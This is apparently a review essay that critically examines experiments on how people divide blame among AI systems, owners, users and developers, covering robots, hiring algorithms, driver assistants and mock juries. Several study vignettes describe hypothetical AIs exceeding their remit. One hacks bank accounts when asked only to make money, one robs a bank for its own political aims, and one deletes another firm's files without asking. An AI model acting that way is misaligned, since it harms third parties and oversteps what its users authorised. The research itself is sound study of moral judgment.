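Ratings of intention may predict judgments of wrongness less well for machines because people are unsure what the question means. If one participant takes "intentional" to mean that the machine followed its program and another takes it to mean malice, their answers won't reliably predict how wrong they think the action was. When the fertilizer story stated what the robot knew, participants gave that knowledge a lot of weight. People may rely on outcomes mainly when they lack better information.

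### Weaker outrage at algorithms

People were less outraged by AeonTech's discrimination when an algorithm was responsible (an average of 61 out of 100) than when the human specialist was (73). Bigman and colleagues found the same pattern in stories about race and age, in a British sample of about 1,500 people and among Norwegian technology workers, though the size of the difference varied a lot. Among the Norwegians, the difference was larger for those who said they knew more about AI, so ignorance of how algorithms work is unlikely to be the cause.

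The researchers think people were less outraged at the algorithm because they don't think an algorithm is prejudiced. Participants rated whether the screener was sexist, disliked women, was prejudiced and did not want to hire women for skilled jobs. The combined score was 59 for the algorithm and 75 for the specialist, and in a mediation analysis this accounted for the whole difference in outrage. Perceived intention made a smaller, separate contribution. But these are correlations, and people who are already angry may be more likely to rate the screener as sexist.

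Two further experiments varied the apparent motive directly, with conflicting results. In the first, the algorithm came from a company known for treating women either badly or well. Outrage was 5.83 out of 7 with the sexist company, almost the same as for a human who discriminated (5.85), and 4.96 with the egalitarian one. This supports the explanation, although participants may also have been angry about how the sexist company treated its own staff.

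In the second study, 737 people read one of two descriptions of the algorithm, either as a calculating tool or as "just like a human being", with tastes and opinions of its own. The human-like description raised perceived prejudice from 46 to 60, but outrage was 52 in both groups. Based on the relationship between prejudice and outrage in this study, outrage should have risen by about 9 points. The study was large enough to detect such a rise, since the margin of error was about 5 points.

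Bigman and colleagues suggest that the human-like description also made people more trusting and forgiving, which cancelled the increase. That is possible, but they did not measure either. Perceived motive may instead have less influence on outrage than the correlations imply. The effects of mentalistic wording on judgments of robots' side effects were also hard to predict.

People may not see less prejudice in algorithms than in humans. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies with 1,252 people in which participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who discriminated in the same way. Lower perceived motive plausibly explains some of the weaker outrage at algorithms, but the evidence doesn't support treating it as the whole explanation.

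Using an algorithm also reduced outrage at the discrimination more clearly than outrage at the company. In another study, before people learned of any discrimination, they were angrier with AeonTech for using an algorithm (24 out of 100) than for using a specialist (11). Learning of the discrimination increased their anger less when the company had used an algorithm, but they ended up about equally angry in both cases (64.5 and 60, not a significant difference). Motive mattered more when the question was legal. When 225 men read that female applicants were suing under a law that required intentional prejudice, their agreement that the company was liable averaged 49 if it had used the algorithm and 67 if it had used the specialist.

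### Giving the AI a mind

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) tested whether people blame an AI more when they see it as having a mind. The first of its three studies used five stories based on real incidents. In one, an AI called Mia tags photos of a user's African American friends as gorillas. In another, an AI gives high-status people priority for COVID-19 vaccines, much as an algorithm at Stanford's medical center put administrators ahead of front-line doctors in 2020.

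Each of the 180 participants read three stories. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the AI's agency (how far it was aware, could plan and could make intentional decisions) and its experience (how far it had emotions and a personality). The averages were low, at 2.54 for agency and 1.57 for experience. Participants then divided responsibility among four parties, giving an average of 40% to the programmer, 35% to the company, 17% to the government and 8% to the AI.

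Each additional point of perceived mind went with 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and 3 points less for the company. In the other two studies, Joo tested whether perceiving a mind caused this difference by having some participants read about a human-like AI and others about an AI without a personality. The second study had 163 participants and used the vaccine story and one about news censorship. The human-like AI in the vaccine story was Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who likes coffee, owns a dog and loves *Star Wars*. The third study had 101 participants and used a story in which a video service shows a three-year-old a violent cartoon. Its human-like AI was Tony, a fun-loving guitarist who "can make intentional decisions".

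| Party | Study 2: fault from 1 to 7, plain AI | Study 2: human-like AI | Study 3: share of responsibility, plain AI | Study 3: human-like AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.36 | 3.03 | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| Programmer | 5.78 | 6.13 | 22.5% | 25.4% |
| Company | 5.63 | 6.04 | 29.5% | 23.2% |
| Government | 5.02 | 5.23 | 11.2% | 11.1% |
| AI management team | not included | not included | 31.0% | 30.1% |

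In both studies, participants blamed the AI more when it seemed human, but they never blamed it much. Even when Tay was described as having a dog and a favorite film, they rated Tay about half as much at fault as the programmers. The evidence from the third study is also fragile. Joo used one-tailed tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction, and got p-values of .04 for the AI and .045 for the company. With the usual two-tailed tests, both p-values would be about twice as large and exceed the .05 threshold.

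The second study's result is firmer (p = .02), but the descriptions differed in more than the AI's personality. Participants read either that "Tay determined the order" of vaccinations or that the program "was used to determine" it. The second wording presents the AI as a tool, so it could reduce the AI's blame regardless of what people think about its mind.

None of the three studies measured whether people thought the AI intended the harm in the story. The closest measure is the agency rating, which covers the ability to make intentional decisions in general. Tony's rating averaged only 3.5 out of 7, although the story explicitly described him as having this ability. Readers evidently didn't fully accept the story's description of his mind.

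Joo describes the company's smaller share in the first and third studies as a sign of scapegoating. But the shares in those studies had to add up to 100%, so a larger share for the AI meant a smaller share for someone else. In the second study, where participants rated each party separately, the fault attributed to the company, the programmer and the government rose slightly, though none of these increases was statistically significant.

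## Dividing blame among the machine, its owner, its user and its developer

Joo asked some participants to divide responsibility as shares of 100% and others to rate each party separately. These two methods correspond to two models of how people assign blame.

In the first model, a given harm comes with a fixed amount of blame, *T*, which people divide:

machine + owner + user + developer = *T*

In the first model, people divide a fixed total of blame, so if the machine's share rises by 10 points, everyone else's combined share must fall by 10. This is the strictest form of blame shifting. In the second model, people judge each party by what that party did, much as a court can convict two people of the same burglary without halving either sentence. Ratings can then rise together, or one can rise while the others stay the same.

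To tell the models apart, an experiment has to change one party while keeping the harm and everyone else's conduct the same, and few experiments fully do this. A worse harm could raise everyone's blame even in the first model, by increasing *T*. If the new version of the story also makes the user behave better, the user's blame should fall in both models.

### A company that puts a robot in charge

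In their second fertilizer experiment, Kneer and Stuart tested whether people blame the owner less when the robot is more sophisticated. Jarvis knows of the pollution risk in all three versions of the robot. The simplest version has concepts such as "potato", "dollar" and "yield", but not "pollution" or "human health". A semi-sophisticated version has all of these concepts, can hold a conversation, and forms hypotheses about what people are thinking (theory of mind). The most sophisticated version also has something like emotions. It learns "distress", for example, by associating it with a low battery or an overheating motor.

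The simplest version is a little incoherent, since the robot is aware of a risk of pollution but has no concept of pollution. Participants seem to have resolved this by deciding that the robot didn't really know about the risk. They then answered similar questions about Shill & Co., the company that owns Jarvis. The table shows the effect of the robot's sophistication on each rating as a partial eta squared.

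| Rating | Robot | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Knew of the risk to people's health ("recklessness") | .347 | .036 |
| Acted wrongly | .003 | .071 |
| Deserves blame | .131 | .017 |

Participants rated the simplest robot as much less reckless and blameworthy than the other two. Ratings of those two did not differ detectably, so emotions made no visible difference. When the robot was more sophisticated, participants thought the company had been less reckless (p = .002) and had acted less wrongly (p < .001), but the change in how much they blamed the company was only marginally significant (p = .055).

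Kneer and Stuart conclude that people partly excuse a company that uses a more sophisticated system, shifting some of the blame to the machine. They warn that companies could exploit this, and advise caution about attributing rich mental states to AI.

The evidence that blame shifted from the company to the robot is weak. If the two better robots are treated as one group, the published effect sizes imply that the robot's blame rose by about 0.8 standard deviations while the company's fell by about 0.3. Even if all the blame the company lost went to the robot, it would account for only about a third of the increase in the robot's blame.

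Blame may not have shifted from the company to the robot, because the questions concerned different acts. Participants rated Jarvis's blame for using the fertilizer, but the company's blame for having Jarvis manage the fields. Putting a robot that doesn't understand pollution in charge of farmland is a worse decision than choosing one that does. People could blame the company less for the better decision without moving any blame to the robot.

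Of the three company ratings, blame changed the least, which fits this simpler explanation better. If participants were moving blame from the company to the robot, blame should have changed the most, and there would be no obvious reason for ratings of the company's knowledge to change. A fairer test would be to ask participants how much the company deserves blame for the fertilizer.

### An AI that hacks a bank

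Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, report five experiments about one crime. A user called Henry Brown asks a popular AI system to "generate money quickly". He doesn't suggest anything illegal, but the AI decides that hacking bank accounts is the best way, and the bank and its customers lose millions of dollars. British and American participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so the ratings didn't have to add up to a fixed total.

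In the first experiment, 50 people gave the AI an average of 78.4 for blame and the user 45. They also rated the AI as more of a cause of the losses (80.4 against 42.2) and better able to foresee them (67.9 against 38.1). Of their written explanations, 26% referred to intention or foresight, 20% to autonomy and 18% to the breaking of a norm.

The AI hacks into the accounts to get the money, so the hacking is a means rather than a side effect, and readers have little reason to doubt that it was intentional. These experiments therefore can't show how people divide blame when a machine foresees a harm that doesn't help it reach its goal. An AI that makes money by legal trading and predicts that its trades will crash the bank's computers would be a closer match to the chairman. People might blame that AI less, but nobody knows whether they would then blame the user or the developer more.

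The other four experiments changed who did what. The table gives the average blame in each version.

| Story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for money (first experiment) | 45.0 | 78.4 | |
| User tells the AI to hack the bank | 86.7 | 47.4 | |
| User asks for money | 49.7 | 73.7 | |
| User only mentions wanting campaign funds | 49.4 | 73.2 | |
| AI tells the user to hack the bank | 87.1 | 57.3 | |
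| AI tells the user to make money; user decides to hack | 93.9 | 25.9 | |
| User tells the AI to hack; developer knew of the danger | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
| User asks for money; developer tested too little | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |
| User tells the AI to hack; AI described in two parts | 92.9 | 48.1 and 49.7 | |
| User asks for money; AI described in two parts | 28.2 | 69.9 and 79.3 | |

The second experiment varied how much the AI decided for itself. The user got most of the blame when he ordered the hacking, but the AI got most of it when hacking was its own choice. In a third version, the user asked for nothing and only mentioned that he wanted funds for a political campaign. The AI, which had come to value influence, robbed the bank for its own purposes. The user's average blame rating was still 49.4, almost the same as when he asked for the money. Perhaps people hesitate to give a zero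 when a questionnaire asks how much somebody is to blame. Participants also disagreed a lot about how much to blame him (the standard deviation was 35), which the average doesn't show.

Blame for the user and the AI adds up to 134 when the user orders the hacking, and to 123 in each of the other two versions. The totals don't differ significantly (p = .196), which is consistent with people dividing a fixed amount of blame between the two. However, the user's conduct also differs, since he orders a crime in the first version and makes a harmless request in the others. People judging him only on his own conduct would also blame him less in those two versions, whatever they thought of the AI.

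In the third experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. The human always got more blame than the AI in the same role. For ordering the hacking, the human got 87 and the AI 57. For carrying out that order, the human got 87 and the AI 47. When the hacker had only been told to make money, the human hacker got 94 and the AI hacker 74. These comparisons combine separate groups of participants, and the swapped story, in which the AI wants to fund its own political campaign, is rather far-fetched, but gaps of 20 to 40 points are large.

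Carro and Lagnado suggest autonomy as the reason, since a person can refuse a criminal instruction, whereas an AI may seem to have been compelled. This fits the versions with an explicit order, but it explains less well why an AI that chose by itself to hack the bank still got 20 points less than a human who did the same.

### What happens when a developer joins the story

The fourth experiment comes closest to separating the two models, because it adds a party to a harm that stays the same. In one version the developer failed to carry out adequate security tests. Compare the blame in that story with the blame when the user asks for money and no developer appears:

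| | Without developer | With developer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 73.7 | 68.5 | −5.2 |
| User | 49.7 | 36.4 | −13.3 |
| Developer | | 82.2 | +82.2 |
| Total | 123.4 | 187.1 | +63.7 |

The result is much closer to people judging each party separately than to them dividing a fixed amount of blame, though a modest amount did shift to the developer. If people had a fixed 123.4 points to give out and gave 82.2 to the developer, only 41.2 would remain for the AI and the user together. If they judged each party entirely separately, the AI and the user would have kept all 123.4. The two actually received 104.9, and the 18.5 points they lost offset about 23% of the developer's blame.

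Even that modest shift disappears when the user orders the hacking. In this scenario, the developer learns in testing that the AI can suggest attacks on banks but releases it anyway to beat competitors. Participants gave the developer a blame rating of 77.8, but they blamed the user and the AI about as much as in the version without a developer.

The stories differ in other ways that could affect the comparison. In the version with the harmless request, the user also goes grocery shopping and leaves the AI unsupervised, although the developer expects users to keep watch. That should make him look worse, so the true shift away from him may be larger than 13 points. But the story without the developer says the user wanted the money for a political campaign. The story with the developer doesn't mention this, which could account for some of the shift.

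Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a developer lowers people's judgments of the user but not of the AI. The statistics don't support this contrast for blame. The drop in blame for the user was barely significant (p = .044) and the drop for the AI was not significant, but the two drops did not differ significantly.

The contrast also depends on the choice of comparison group. The story in the first experiment has no political campaign, so it matches the story with the developer more closely. With that story as the baseline, the user's blame fell by about 9 points and the AI's by about 10. By a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations, the AI's fall is just significant (p ≈ .04) and the user's is not (p ≈ .17), the reverse of the published finding. The combined fall is about 18.5 points with either baseline, so the estimate of how much blame shifted is more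 reliable than the claim about who lost it.

The fifth experiment describes the AI as two parts instead of adding a person to the story. A language model works out the steps, and an "agentic tool" carries them out. When the user had asked only for money, his blame fell to 28.2, a larger drop than adding the developer had caused. The two parts of the AI received blame ratings of 69.9 and 79.3, each about as high as the whole AI's earlier rating.

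Participants don't seem to have divided a fixed amount of responsibility, since the total rose from 123 to 177 when the AI was split in two. They didn't judge each party entirely separately either, because Brown's rating fell by more than 20 points even though he did nothing different. Carro and Lagnado think participants spread responsibility over more contributors. The longer account of how the machine planned and carried out the theft may also have made Brown's two or three words of instruction look less important. His rating did not fall when he had ordered the crime.

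Carro and Lagnado argue that their results count against the responsibility gap, because participants readily blamed a developer. The results do show that people blame a human even when an AI chose the harmful act. But the responsibility gap is usually a claim about whether anyone *deserves* blame, which can't be determined by a survey.

### Explanations, designers and users

People who design AI systems often argue that a system should explain its decisions, partly so that humans remain accountable for them. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) tested whether such explanations shift blame from the machine to the people behind it. Across three studies, 1,153 participants assigned blame to the AI, its developer and the organization using it, rating each from 0 to 6.

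In the first study, a technology company's hiring system rejects a woman named Taylor. The rejection comes with no reason, with the reason that she lacks experience, or with the reason that she is a woman. In the other two studies, a hospital's system classifies Taylor as a non-critical patient, and after an eight-hour wait she either gets medication or dies.

Across the three studies, all three parties received about as much blame when the system gave an innocent reason as when it gave none. Only a discriminatory reason changed the blame, and mainly for the humans. In the hiring study, it raised the developer's blame from 3.51 to 5.25 and the company's from 3.91 to 5.07, while the AI's blame hardly changed (3.25 and 3.18).

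Open discrimination is a worse wrong than an unexplained rejection, so there may have been more blame to divide. The fixed-amount model could therefore still hold, even though the developer and the company gained 2.9 points between them and the AI lost almost nothing. In the larger hospital study, the patient's death raised blame for the AI from 2.74 to 3.54, for the developer from 4.02 to 4.47, and for the hospital from 4.35 to 5.17. Participants may have judged each party separately, or they may have divided a larger total.

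Lima and colleagues offer two explanations for why the discriminatory reason did not change how much people blamed the AI. One is Bigman's suggestion that people don't believe an algorithm is prejudiced. They also propose that people blame each party for what it controls. A developer decides how a system reaches and explains its decisions, and discrimination affected the developer's blame most. A hospital decides whether to rely on the system for sick patients, and the patient's death affected the hospital's blame most. The second explanation is plausible, but the studies did not measure how much control participants thought each party had over these decisions.

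The participants' own reasons are more informative about blame shifting. Lima and colleagues sorted the explanations that people gave for their rating of the AI, and compared the ratings that went with each kind of explanation, taking the story they had read into account. Three of the groups show quite different patterns:

| Reason given | Difference in AI's blame | Difference in developer's blame |
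|---|---|---|
| The machine made the decision, or is to blame | +1.77 | +0.33 |
| A machine cannot be blamed | −1.36 | −0.29 |
| The machine only follows its programming | −1.02 | +0.51 |

People in the first group blamed the machine a lot more and the developer slightly more. The second group blamed the machine much less and the developer perhaps a little less. Only people who mentioned programming seem to have shifted blame from the machine to the developer, adding about half a point to the developer for every point they took off the machine.

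So both models may be right about different people. Someone who regards the AI as an extension of its developer will shift blame between the two, while someone who regards it as a separate wrongdoer will not. These are correlations, however, and some people give everyone high ratings, which would make blame for the AI and the developer rise together whatever they believed. Lima and colleagues tried to change people's views directly by telling some of them that the hospital's system had learned its decisions without explicit rules, but this made very little difference to how much control they thought the developer had.

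The hospital's system misjudges a patient, and nothing in the story indicates that it predicted the patient's death. The death is therefore closer to an accident on the machine's part than to a side effect it foresaw.

### Changing only what the machine is called

For *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) wrote 24 short accounts of accidents, each in two versions that differed by only a word or two. In one account, a worker in a car plant is repairing a conveyor belt when a metal rod impales their shoulder. The rod is being moved by "an autonomous fabrication robot" in one version and "a fabrication machine" in the other. In the first study, 145 participants each read eight accounts and rated, from 1 to 7, how much the machine and the manager responsible for safety were each to blame.

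Calling the machine a "robot" raised its blame by 0.29 points. The manager's blame rose by 0.03, whereas blame shifting would predict a fall. The confidence interval (−0.08 to 0.15) allows for a fall of at most 0.08 points. It excludes the 0.29-point fall that the fixed-amount model would predict if the manager were the only other person to blame, so this is stronger evidence than a non-significant difference alone. Dawtry and Callan did not ask about the manufacturer or the injured worker, so blame could have shifted from one of them instead.

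The third study is less decisive. It gave 282 people a description of an armed humanoid robot as either more or less sophisticated in its sensors, its planning and its freedom from human oversight. The robot fires its machine gun during a raid, in unclear circumstances, and a girl later dies of her wounds. Blame for the robot was 3.53 when it was more sophisticated and 2.95 when it was less so. The commanding officer's blame stayed at about 5.0, and the technical operator's fell from 4.90 to 4.73, a difference that chance could easily explain.

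The two humans together lost 0.18 points of blame, while the robot gained 0.58. But the margin of error on the 0.18 is roughly 0.7, so the humans may have lost as much blame as the robot gained. People who blamed the robot more blamed the officer slightly less (a correlation of −.16), but did not blame the operator less. In both versions, the humans clearly got far more blame than the robot.

### Drivers and their assistants

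Studies of cars have found more evidence that blame shifts than studies of factories have, but their results are less consistent. Dawtry and Callan summarize earlier research in which people blamed the person in the driving seat less, and others such as the manufacturer more, when the car had greater autonomy. That would mean blame shifts mainly from one human party to another, and less to the car itself.

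Studies also differ on whether people blame an automated driver more or less than a human one. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) contrasts two findings. When a human and an automated system share the driving and both make a mistake, people blame the automated system less. But Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more in all the situations tested. The findings needn't conflict, since people can also blame the human when the driving is shared.

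Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, studied an AI assistant that only warns a human driver, either by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The assistant is either active or inactive, and the driver either crashes or narrowly avoids a crash. In the main study, 746 people rated how much they agreed that the driver and the assistant were responsible, on a scale from −100 to 100.

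After a crash, participants rated the driver's responsibility 28 points lower and the assistant's 47 points higher if the assistant had been active, but they still rated the driver 68 points above the active assistant. When there was no crash, the driver's rating was 43 points lower and the assistant's 137 points higher if the assistant had been active, which made the two about equally responsible for the good result. Ratings were the same whether the assistant used voice or vibration. Participants gave the assistant credit even though they agreed that it was a tool.

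The assistant got much more credit for a narrow escape than blame for a crash. This reverses the pattern in the chairman's case, but a warning system exists to prevent crashes, so avoiding one is its goal rather than a side effect.

A second study with 194 people replaced the AI in the crash story with an ordinary, non-AI warning device. Longin and colleagues report that responsibility was no longer shared, and conclude that intelligence causes the sharing. This is convincing for the device, whose responsibility did not rise when it was active, but not for the driver. The driver's responsibility rating was 17 points lower with the device switched on, and the published confidence interval for that difference (5.6 to 28.7) excludes zero, although the paper's main statistical test was not significant (p = .156). The 28-point fall with the AI is not clearly larger than this 17-point fall. Some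 of the drop in the driver's responsibility may therefore come from having any warning system, rather than from blame shifting to the AI.

### How much of the blame moves

These experiments used different scales, but they can be compared by the percentage of one party's increase in blame that was offset by decreases for the others. This percentage should be 100% under the fixed-amount model and zero if people judge each party entirely separately.

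| Change to the story | Gain | Change for the other parties | Share offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sophisticated farm robot (Kneer and Stuart) | about 0.8 standard deviations | about −0.3 | about a third |
| Developer added, harmless request (Carro and Lagnado) | 82.2 | −18.5 | 23% |
| Developer added, criminal order (Carro and Lagnado) | 77.8 | +2.6 | none |
| "Robot" instead of "machine" (Dawtry and Callan) | 0.29 | +0.03 | none |
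| More sophisticated military robot (Dawtry and Callan) | 0.58 | −0.18 | 31% |
| Active AI assistant, crash (Longin and colleagues) | 47 | −28 | 60% |

None of the figures is close to 100%, and several are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The two highest also have the clearest alternative explanations, since the farming company made a better choice of robot and the driver's responsibility also fell with an ordinary device. The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that there is a fixed amount of blame to divide. In favorable conditions, one party's blame may still fall by perhaps a quarter or a third of what the other party gains.

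New information seems to reduce a person's blame only if it gives people a reason to think better of that person. A safety manager has the same duties whether or not the machine is a robot, and the manager's blame does not change. A developer's carelessness does not make a man who orders a bank robbery less guilty. But someone who made a vague request or relied on a warning system looks more like a bystander once people learn more about the other party. Nobody has tested this interpretation directly, but it would explain why adding a negligent developer to the story reduced the blame on the innocent user and not on the criminal one.

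One worry is that companies could avoid blame by presenting their systems as clever and autonomous. Doing so will probably raise the blame for the system, but it should protect the company only if it also persuades people that the company behaved reasonably or could not have prevented the harm. In the studies that measured blame for each party separately, developers and organizations usually got more blame than the AI did.

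### When people share the work with an AI

Some experiments seem to show that working with a machine increases the blame a person receives instead of reducing it. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 people. In the studies' scenario, a bank employee assesses loan applications with either a colleague or an AI system. An audit later finds that the team did harm, for example by discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay. The scenario doesn't indicate which member of the team was at fault.

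Participants who imagined themselves as the employee took more responsibility when their teammate was an AI. Their average ratings were 47.8 out of 100 with an AI and 40.8 with a human colleague in the first study (p = .036), and 58.9 and 48.5 in the third. In the second study, participants who judged someone else's team also gave the human employee more responsibility with an AI teammate (about 65) than with a human one (between 51 and 54). Ratings did not differ detectably between teams that had falsified clients' finances and teams that had only mixed up some file numbers.

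Nyilasy and colleagues find this surprising, because people usually prefer to blame someone else, and an AI seems an easy target. They attribute the result to autonomy. Participants thought the human had much more freedom to decide than the AI, and in a mediation analysis this perception accounted for a little under half of the difference in responsibility. Neither how much of a mind participants saw in the AI nor a feeling that AI threatened their worth as employees explained the difference.

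However, participants in at least the last three studies answered on sliders with one teammate at each end. Because the two shares must add up to a fixed total, such a slider measures the human's responsibility relative to the teammate's, and the answer can change even if nobody's view of the human has. Suppose that, on separate scales, someone would give the employee 50, a human colleague 50 and an AI 30. The employee's share would then rise from 50% with the colleague (50 out of 100) to 62.5% with the AI (50 out of 80), only because the person holds the AI less responsible than the colleague.

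That invented example produces a shift of about the size that Nyilasy and colleagues found. The slider in the first study is the best evidence that people accept more responsibility themselves, because its ends were labelled "I am not responsible" and "I am responsible". Even there, the instructions told participants to divide responsibility between themselves and the teammate, and the difference was the smallest of the four studies. Separate ratings for each teammate would easily settle the question. It would also be useful to know what people do when the mistake is their own and their job depends on the answer, since accepting blame for an imaginary loan has no consequences.

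The results fit the bank-hacking experiments, in which a human got more blame than an AI in the same role. They also show how much the form of the question can matter. With one slider, people appear to move blame from the AI to the human, while the same opinions on separate scales would show only a lower rating for the AI. Some institutions outside the laboratory also require a fixed total. A jury that divides legal fault into percentages can raise one party's share only by lowering another's, and *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* examines what mock jurors do with the AI's share when they can no longer assign it to the AI.

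## Mock juries and surveys on punishment and payment

Rating an AI system's blame in a study has no financial consequences, but the division of fault in a lawsuit decides who loses money and how much. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide the fault for harms involving generative AI. Participants could assign a share to the AI at first, but not later.

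### Four lawsuits

Each participant judged two of four civil cases. In every case, the victim lost $100,000 and sued both the person who used the AI and the company that developed and deployed it.

| Case | What happens | Answers that gave the AI some fault |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI for feedback. The company trains the AI on it, other users extract long passages, and the author loses his book deal. | 39.6% |
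| Data loss | A restaurant owner asks an AI to fix his slow website. It deletes old files from a shared server without asking, and most of them belong to an electronics store. | 37.1% |
| Fake kidnapping | A fan posts fake recordings of an influencer crying for help, one of them made with AI. A scammer uses one to trick her husband. | 15.6% |
| Weight-loss plan | A man with a kidney condition ignores an AI's advice to see a doctor first. He follows its diet and also fasts, as a friend suggested. | 9.5% |

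None of these harms is a side effect that the AI foresaw. The AI deleted the files to free space, but it assumed they were irrelevant, so the store's loss was an accident.

Participants first learned a simplified legal test, under which someone is at fault if they acted without reasonable care, the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and a reasonable observer could have foreseen it. They then divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI. Of the 190 people who passed the comprehension checks for both cases, 36% assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case.

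Nearly two-thirds of the participants never assigned any fault to the AI, although the form listed it as an option. The stories name only the user and the company as defendants, which may have discouraged some people from blaming the AI. All the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, which is not true of most real juries.

Participants who blamed the AI saw it differently. One gave it 65% of the fault for the data loss because it had not checked with anyone, and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Another gave it 35% but pointed out that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it. Participants who attributed more mind to the AI systems they use every day assigned little or no more fault to the AI in the stories (correlations of .12 and .11, neither clearly different from zero). Joo found a clearer link between perceived mind and responsibility, but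 asked about the mind of the AI in the story rather than of AI systems in everyday use.

### Where the AI's share went

The researchers then told participants that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. In the manuscript case, three participants had each initially assigned 10% of the fault to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI, but they handled the AI's 15% very differently the second time.

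The table shows their new divisions and what the author would recover of his $100,000. It assumes that his own fault reduces his compensation and that each defendant pays only their own share.

| What the juror did | Author | Company | Editor | Author recovers | Author recovers if the editor has no money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's whole share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
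| Raised every share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| Reduced the company's share | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for the shift of the AI's share of blame to the victim or the user, and they measure it in two ways. Absolute leakage is the AI's original share minus the increase in the company's share. It is 0 points for the first juror (15 − 15), 8 for the second (15 − 7) and 25 for the third (15 + 10, because the company's share fell). Proportional leakage is how far the company's share falls below what it would be if everyone's share had grown in proportion, which here is 40 ÷ 0.85, or about 47%. By this measure, leakage is zero for the second juror and about 17 points for the third.

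Of the 97 answers that had given the AI some fault, 71 (73%) showed absolute leakage. The leakage went only to the user in 31 answers, only to the victim in 23, and to both in 17. Proportional leakage occurred in 26 (27%) of the 95 answers for which the researchers could calculate it.

The 73% is alarming only if the company ought to take the AI's whole share of the fault. Most of those jurors seem to have kept roughly the same view of the three remaining parties and adjusted the numbers to total 100 again. The 27% is better evidence that people changed their minds about who was at fault, but some of it may be ordinary wavering, since no comparison group divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the form.

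### What current law does with an AI's share

Under current American tort law, which covers compensation for wrongs such as carelessness, a court cannot hold an AI at fault or order it to pay. A mock juror who assigns 15% of the blame to an AI is expressing an opinion that a real juror could not enter on a verdict form.

Judges have precedents for both of the simpler ways of reassigning the AI's share of fault. An employer is generally liable for an employee's whole share. In one Pennsylvania case, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the court treated the employer as 64% at fault. If courts applied the same rule to AI, a company that deployed one would take the AI's whole share. But when a defendant is bankrupt, American courts usually divide that defendant's share among the remaining parties in proportion to their own shares. A California court turned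 shares of 10% and 40% into 20% and 80% this way. Neither rule supports the third juror, who made the author pay more because the AI couldn't.

Product liability law can also make a company pay, even without proof that it was careless. The European Union's new rules do this for AI products released from December 9, 2026. No American state has enacted such a rule specifically for AI.

### Rules with a threshold

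States also differ in how a plaintiff's own fault affects his compensation. If a jury finds him 10% at fault, he loses a tenth of his compensation under comparative negligence, but all of it under contributory negligence, where any fault bars recovery. A compromise rule denies him compensation only if he is at least 50% at fault.

The rules for dividing payment between defendants differ in similar ways. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only for their own share of the fault. Under joint and several liability, a defendant with even 1% of the fault may have to pay everything the author is owed, which protects the author if the editor has no money. A compromise version applies joint and several liability only to a defendant with at least 51% of the fault.

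Nguyen and colleagues wanted to know whether jurors would adjust their findings to get the result they preferred. They taught about two-thirds of participants one of the four rules with a threshold, and taught the rest only rules without a threshold. Everyone then divided the fault a third time while a calculator showed how much each party would pay.

Few people moved across a threshold, with moves in 10 of 258 answers (3.9%) from people who had learned a rule with a threshold and 3 of 131 (2.3%) from people who had not. Nine of the 10 moves in the first group helped the victim. No single rule had a significant effect, but across all four combined, learning a rule with a threshold made an outcome on the victim's side about 4 percentage points more likely (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

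Some of the changes in assigned fault look deliberate. One juror cut the victim's fault from 50% to 49% and repeated almost the same reasons. Another raised the company's fault from 10% to 51%, now assuming that the company had led the editor to believe the manuscript would be safe, which the story does not mention. Nguyen and colleagues report that no juror who explained such a change acknowledged its effect on the money, although one wrote that the company "should be fined at a higher rate".

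The experiment was a weak test of some rules. Jurors who had already found in the victim's favor had no reason to change their answers. Only 14 of the 58 answers from people who learned about contributory negligence had given the victim between 1% and 20% of the fault, the range in which the researchers expected jurors to be tempted to change their answers. Eli Best and John Donohue found that real juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the fault in states where doing so bars all compensation. That comparison can't prove that the rule caused the difference, but it is a reason not to assume that jurors ignore thresholds.

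### Judging the person who relied on the machine

An AI's presence can also change how jurors judge the human who used it. Avery (2022), in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, studied cases in which a machine hands a decision over to a person and harm follows. One involved a semi-autonomous car and another a racially biased algorithm that advised on bail. People eligible for jury service put most of the fault on the human who took over, even when that person had little chance of doing well. When one human handed over to another, they divided the fault equally. They also assigned more fault to a party the more capable of morality they thought it was, which may explain why they blamed the machine less.

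However, following a machine's advice can work in the human's favor. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) described a doctor who chooses a chemotherapy dose that harms the patient. An AI recommends either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor accepts or rejects the advice. Participants acting as jurors rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

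Among doctors who gave the standard dose, the average was 5.77 if the AI had recommended that dose and 4.55 if it had not. Among those who gave the high dose, the averages were 5.09 and 3.87. At both doses, the average was about 1.2 points higher when the doctor agreed with the AI.

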